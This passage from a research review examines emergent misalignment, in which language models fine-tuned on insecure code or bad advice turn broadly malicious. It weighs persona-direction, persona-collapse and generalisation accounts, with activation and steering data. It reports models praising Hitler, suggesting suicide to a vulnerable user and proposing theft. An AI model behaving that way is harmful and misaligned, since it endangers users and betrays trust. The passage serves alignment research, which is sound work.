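In all of these accounts, fine-tuning is assumed to select or strengthen a character. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to represent different characters and keep them apart. Misaligned behavior would then come less from the model playing a villain than from its losing the ability to play any character consistently.

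The experiment used two GPT models and two Qwen models, each in its original form, after training on insecure code, and after training on secure code. Every version took on the roles of 100 ordinary personas, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and answered a 30-item questionnaire about moral judgements, with each question repeated ten times. After training on insecure code, answers moved to the extremes of the scale. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after training on secure code. A measure of consistency across repeated questions also fell, by an average of 75% with insecure code and 60% with secure code, so much of this instability comes from fine-tuning in general.

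The models could still answer knowledge questions about as well as before, which counts against a general loss of ability. A simple change of character doesn't explain the answers well either. The original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when Costa and Vicente told them to play toxic characters, but the models trained on insecure code mostly rated both highly when given no role.

For evidence from activations, they recorded Qwen3-235B's response to 1,000 persona prompts and calculated the participation ratio,

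(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. This gives the effective number of dimensions in which the personas differ. Four equal variances of 1 give 16/4 = 4, while variances of 3.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give about 1.4. Moving every persona by the same amount along a malice direction would leave the ratio unchanged, because it wouldn't affect the differences between them.

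After training on insecure code, the ratio in the final layer was 10.5% below the original model's. This drop was about 7 percentage points larger than the one after training on secure code. A uniform shift can't produce this. But averaged over all 94 layers, the extra drop was only about half a percentage point, and each kind of training was run once. Costa and Vicente say that collapse can accompany a shift towards a bad character, so the finding doesn't refute the other studies.

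Two earlier results suggest that collapse isn't the main cause. Nadaf made a model misaligned by adding a subspace without changing its weights, so training can't have damaged its ability to represent characters. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment in their insecure-code model to 0.1% with 120 examples of secure code. Repairing a broken ability would presumably take more examples, though they didn't check whether the realigned model could play other characters normally.

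## Which parts of the character results were to be expected

By the end of 2024, a reader of the work on sentiment, truth, honesty and refusal could have argued that characters would have directions too. The argument goes like this:

1. Researchers can read many high-level properties from activations along a direction.
2. They can often steer a property with a direction that reads it.
3. Some behaviours depend on a single direction.
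4. A character is the same kind of property.
5. So a character should have a direction.

The premises don't guarantee the conclusion, because "many", "often" and "some" allow exceptions, and a character might be one. How strongly they support it depends on how typical the successful cases are and how closely a character resembles them. The argument also doesn't cover fine-tuning, which is where the character results began.

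The premise about reading has the most evidence, but little follows from it. Almost any two sets of texts have a direction that separates them, and a direction can also separate new texts while tracking a related property, as the honesty direction tracked obedience. A reader in 2024 could have been confident that some direction would separate malicious replies from kind ones, but much less confident that it would represent malice.

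The premise about steering holds on average, with many exceptions. The best probe for utility had little effect when used to steer, and in the best-measured model, standard steering vectors shift behavior in the wrong direction on about a third of inputs. Still, it would have been reasonable to predict that some vector would make a model's replies more malicious.

Refusal is the only clear case of a behaviour in free text that depends on one direction, though later work found several directions that control it. One case shows that such behaviours are possible, but not that they are common.

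### Whether a character is the same kind of property

Sentiment and truth are properties of a text, and refusal is a single recognisable act by the model. Malice, by contrast, is a disposition of the model that shows itself in very different acts, such as recommending a dangerous dose or praising a dictator. A single reply is weak evidence of malice, since a model might recommend the dose out of ignorance. To show that a direction represents malice, an experimenter therefore has to test it on many topics, which was unnecessary in the studies of sentiment and refusal.

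The difference between an act and a disposition isn't perfectly sharp. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, a co-author of the original work on emergent misalignment, says that some Anthropic models trained to answer every request, however harmful, also turned out to have malicious tendencies of their own, which Anthropic hadn't intended. But when Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o without safety training, it scored 7% for misalignment and misbehaved only in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Losing the habit of refusing may sometimes worsen a model's character, but apparently not always.

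A disposition is also harder to produce with a fixed vector than refusal is. Adding the refusal direction only has to produce much the same reply to every request, but after adding a malice direction, the later layers still have to determine what a malicious answer about mushrooms or tax returns would be. The honesty results were discouraging because a fixed vector produced only a fifth to a third as much improvement as a vector computed for each question. Evans describes a persona vector as a knob that turns evil up or down, and says that finding the knob doesn't explain how the model understands evil. The vector may do little more than select a character whose details the model stores elsewhere.

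Another difficulty is that malice has no single opposite, whereas the opposite of refusing is complying. Suppose activations consisted of just two numbers and averaged (3, 0) for a malicious speaker, (−1, 0) for a kind one and (0, 2) for the ordinary assistant. Subtracting the kind speaker's average from the malicious speaker's gives (4, 0), while subtracting the assistant's gives (3, −2). These two vectors are about 34 degrees apart, and either could reasonably be called the malice direction.

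There is also a good case that the character results continue earlier work. The 2023 directions for honesty and power-seeking already came from contrasts between characters, and Zou and colleagues looked for them with much the same procedure they used for concepts such as truthfulness. They also cite 2019 work by Schramowski and colleagues in which embeddings of texts grouped along dimensions of commonsense morality, although nobody had taught the model that concept. So by 2023 there was evidence that models represent moral differences, and that an instruction to play a bad character changes activations in a consistent way. Zou and colleagues even used the games to test behaviour across many situations, though with trained adapters instead of a fixed direction.

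The way language models are trained gives a different argument for continuity. Predicting the next word of a text is easier with some idea of who wrote it, and an author's traits tend to carry over from one subject to another. Someone who gives reckless medical advice, for example, is more likely than average to be reckless about money. A summary of the author that applies to any subject would therefore help a model predict text. Nadaf interprets the persona subspace as such a summary. Evans similarly regards the assistant as one more character, built from representations that the model learned while imitating human writers.

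This view also suggests why a narrow lesson might have broad effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a probability of 1% to an author who is malicious on every subject and 0.01% to one who is malicious only when writing code. Insecure code fits both equally well, so general malice remains 100 times as probable as the narrow kind. If a teacher had asked for the code, a decent author would have written it too, so it would not be evidence of malice. Evans also argues that narrow malice is improbable, because an assistant who is ethical about everything except Python would be a very odd personality that hardly appears in the training text. But he adds that neural networks can also learn very specific, almost memorised behaviours, so we can't predict the result of training from this argument alone.

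Some experiments fit this picture well. Evans and his colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 90 harmless facts from Hitler's biography, such as his taste in music, presented as the assistant's answers about itself. The model then gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, although the training data contained no politics. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in o3-mini through reinforcement learning, which only scores the model's answers and gives it no examples to copy. They suggest that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. o3-mini reasons in writing before it answers, and in this reasoning it sometimes referred to a persona such as "AntiGPT".

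These arguments and experiments support the idea that models represent characters, but they don't show that one direction is enough for each character. A summary of an author would presumably need many dimensions. Capturing most of the variation between a few hundred roles took 4 to 19 dimensions, and adding the best feature for malice to GPT-4o reproduced only part of what fine-tuning did. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ markedly in which behaviours have changed, and that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one behaviour. If "misaligned" covers several patterns of behaviour, one direction might capture what they share but not what distinguishes them.

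Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, go further and deny that emergent misalignment is a general evil persona. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 2,000 user prompts lay from the fine-tuning data, and had GPT-5.4 rate the evil in each reply from 0 to 100. They did this for four models fine-tuned on insecure code, and for the same four models without fine-tuning but with an instruction to be evil. If fine-tuning just installed an evil character, distance from the code examples should affect the ratings no more than it does for the models instructed to be evil.

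| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 |

The numbers are rank correlations between distance and evil. In all four fine-tuned models, replies became less evil as prompts got further from the training data. For the prompted villains, the average correlation is close to zero, but the correlations differ widely between models, and for Olmo the two columns are nearly the same. The values are higher than they would be for single prompts because Li and colleagues averaged the ratings within groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise.

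This is good evidence against a complete and uniform change of character. It is weaker evidence against the idea of characters itself, because Evans describes fine-tuned models as mixtures that still sometimes answer as the old helpful persona. In such a mixture, a prompt that resembles the training data could be more likely to bring out the bad persona. The fine-tuned model that Nadaf studied fits this description, since it gave misaligned answers in 58 of 83 groups of questions and none in the other 25.

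The premise therefore holds better for single traits than for whole characters. A trait with two clear opposites, such as reckless and cautious, is similar enough to refusal that a direction for it was a reasonable guess. There was less reason to expect one direction to represent a complete malicious character. It was also unclear whether a direction for bad people in stories would affect the model's own conduct. Evidence that it does came from the 2026 work on pre-training, not from the precedents.

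### The five claims compared

The table shows how far the evidence for each property supports the five claims set out in the first section.

| Claim | Sentiment | Truth | Honesty | Refusal | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One can read it | Yes | Yes for simple facts, less well for harder ones | Reads the instruction better than the lie | Yes, though it overlaps with harm | Yes, in the models compared |
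| One can steer with it | Yes, in small models | Yes, for true/false labels | Weakly with a fixed vector | Yes, in 13 models | Yes, with strength varying by model |
| Removal abolishes it | Mostly | Not shown | Not shown | Largely, for harmful requests | Fully during training in one model, partly afterwards |
| One dimension is enough | Perhaps, for templated reviews | Perhaps, for simple facts in later layers | Not for control | Enough to control safety refusals, but not unique | Not for whole characters |
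| Training moves the model along it | Not tested | Not tested | Only when the objective rewarded it | Little movement found | Yes in several models, but not always along the same direction |

The precedents are most useful in the first two rows, where the character results look much as one would have guessed from them. For removal, that guess would have been based almost entirely on the sentiment and refusal results. The last row has no precedent in which training on another task moved a model along the direction, so the positive character results there are new information.

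### How many precedents there are

The studies that found directions for four properties share too much to count as four separate reasons to expect a fifth. Most compare two sets of texts and take a difference in means or something close to it. Many use models from the same few families, especially Llama and Qwen. They also build on one another. Zou and colleagues, for example, cite the word vectors, the sentiment neuron and the early truth probes as forerunners of their work.

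The character studies aren't an independent test of the idea either, because they reuse methods from the earlier studies and share some of their researchers. In their 2025 work on persona vectors, Chen and colleagues compared a model's activations under prompts to be evil and to be kind, much as the honesty direction was made two years earlier. Nadaf names the refusal study as the template for removing and adding the persona subspace. Andy Arditi, who led the refusal study, also co-wrote the persona vector work, and Neel Nanda worked on both the refusal study and the one by Soligo and colleagues that found directions shared between misaligned models. People who share methods and assumptions can also share mistakes, and they tend to choose properties on which they expect the methods to work.

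A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that malice has a direction that steers it, or odds of 3 to 7. The reader then learns that a study of another property succeeded, and judges this three times as likely if malice has such a direction as if it doesn't. The odds become 9 to 7, or 56%. If the reader instead learns of three such successes and treats them as independent, they multiply the original odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, giving 81 to 7, or 92%.

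The factor of 27 depends on the studies being independent. Suppose each study had a 90% chance of success if malice has a direction and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Three independent studies would all succeed with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 in the first case and 0.3³ = 0.027 in the second, a ratio of 27. If instead the method decides the outcome, so that the three studies succeed or fail together, the chance of three successes is still 90% in the first case and 30% in the second. The factor is then 3, and the reader should stay at 56% however many such studies appear.

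The real situation is somewhere in between. If the second and third successes each added a factor of only 1.3, the result would be about 68%. The refusal study probably deserves more weight than another probe would, because it tested free text in both directions. The sparse autoencoder studies of characters also add new evidence, because they found their directions without contrasting two sets of labelled texts. But a reader who went from doubt to near certainty after 2024 was probably counting some of the evidence more than once.

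### Training along a broad direction

The claim that the precedents never tested is that narrow training moves a model along a broad direction. Let v be a malice direction of length 1, and let h₀(x) and h₁(x) be the activations for a prompt x before and after fine-tuning. The movement along the direction is

m(x) = v · (h₁(x) − h₀(x))

After training on insecure code, m(x) might be large for requests to write code. For emergent misalignment to work through a malice direction, m(x) must also be large when x is about medicine or dinner guests. Even if a model had a perfect malice direction, fine-tuning could still teach the model to write insecure code in some narrower way. Training changed refusal behaviour with little movement along the refusal direction, so the closest precedent suggested that emergent misalignment would not work through a malice direction.

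Evidence on this must therefore come from the character studies, and it is mixed. The toxic persona feature became more active in GPT-4o after training on several kinds of bad advice, and three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice moved in nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues noted that the medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of people asking for advice, and they looked at datasets in other formats. They used Soligo and colleagues' method to extract a direction from each fine-tuned model, then compared the directions of models fine-tuned from the same original model, either Olmo-3.1-32B or Qwen2.5-32B.

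| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and bad taste in films, music and so on | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same bad taste written as code | −0.12 |

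Removing the directions showed an even clearer difference. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. This would not happen if every kind of harmful training used the same malice direction.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the directions were made. The method contrasts a model's misaligned answers with its aligned ones, and models trained on insecure code tend to reply with code, which Wang and colleagues' judge didn't count as misaligned. If the same happened here, the direction would partly separate prose from code, and its low cosine with a direction from medical advice would be less surprising. This wouldn't easily explain why removing the direction tripled the misalignment rate, though that result comes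 from one pair of models.

The format of the data also affected the amount of misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as functions that return the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as replies to people asking for help. On average, the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment. This is somewhat hard to explain if a model infers what kind of author it is imitating, because the author is just as reckless in both formats. The recklessness may be harder to recognise in code. Evans offers a similar explanation for why weaker models react less to insecure code: a model has to understand the vulnerability to recognise what is wrong with the answer.

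In the subspace that Nadaf extracted with prompts, by contrast, code fit in with the other topics. The shared subspace captured 89% of the subspace for a speaker who is reckless about code, compared with 94% for sport. The models differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But they illustrate why finding a broad direction doesn't settle whether training follows it. Telling a model that a programmer is reckless may move it along a direction that training on a reckless programmer's code largely misses.

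Training can also produce a movement that depends on the subject. Evans describes models trained on recipes that were normal except that the fish and seafood dishes contained something poisonous. Asked how to make money quickly, such a model suggested freelancing, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. The misalignment was broad in that it extended from recipes to theft, but it appeared only on maritime subjects. m(x) would presumably be large for prompts about ships and close to zero for most others, though nobody measured activations in this case. No precedent had suggested that a disposition could be confined to a subject in this way.

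Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary, predictable generalisation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and how evil the fine-tuned model's reply was came to −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Since the distance comes from the original model, researchers can calculate it before fine-tuning. But a correlation only ranks prompts. It would be just as strong if the nearest prompts produced slightly rude replies and the furthest polite ones, so nobody could have used it in 2024 to predict that a model trained on insecure code would praise dictators.

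### What researchers expected beforehand

Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by accident. They had trained the insecure-code models for an earlier project on whether models can describe behaviour they have learned, according to Jan Betley's comments in *On Emergent Misalignment*, an essay that collects reactions from the time. The models gave themselves low scores when asked whether they were aligned with human values, so the team decided to check.

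Before publishing, Evans and his colleagues surveyed researchers who didn't know the results. The respondents rated how surprising they would find each item in a long list of possible experiments and outcomes, which included the real ones. Overall, they found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility towards humans. Evans reported this when he announced the paper in February 2025, in a thread that Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) reproduced.

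The survey is better evidence than asking people afterwards, when many said they had expected the results. Mixing the real results with invented ones also kept respondents from guessing which answer the team wanted. But the announcement didn't include scores or the number of respondents, and Evans later called it "a little survey" in the 80,000 Hours interview. Some of the surprise may also reflect how specific the results were, since a researcher could expect training on insecure code to have some bad side effects and still be astonished that the model praised Hitler.

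The survey also asked about behaviour, not activations. Respondents didn't expect narrow training to have such broad effects, although the refusal result had been public for months. They might still have been unsurprised to learn that GPT-4o has a direction for malice. *On Emergent Misalignment* argues that the refusal study is consistent with emergent misalignment but wouldn't have led anyone to predict that a model trained on malicious code would praise Hitler. Wang and colleagues, who had the refusal result in mind when they looked for a few directions, still call the generalisation surprising.

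Evans knows of no theory that predicted the result, though a few people said it fitted what they already believed. The pseudonymous commentator Roon was surprised by how far the effect spread but not by the effect itself, because chatbot personas draw on the characters in a model's original training text. This argument is about characters and doesn't depend on directions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, said he wouldn't have predicted the outcome, but took it as a sign that models tie good things together in "a central preference vector". He was reasoning from the behaviour to the direction, the reverse of the argument from precedents.
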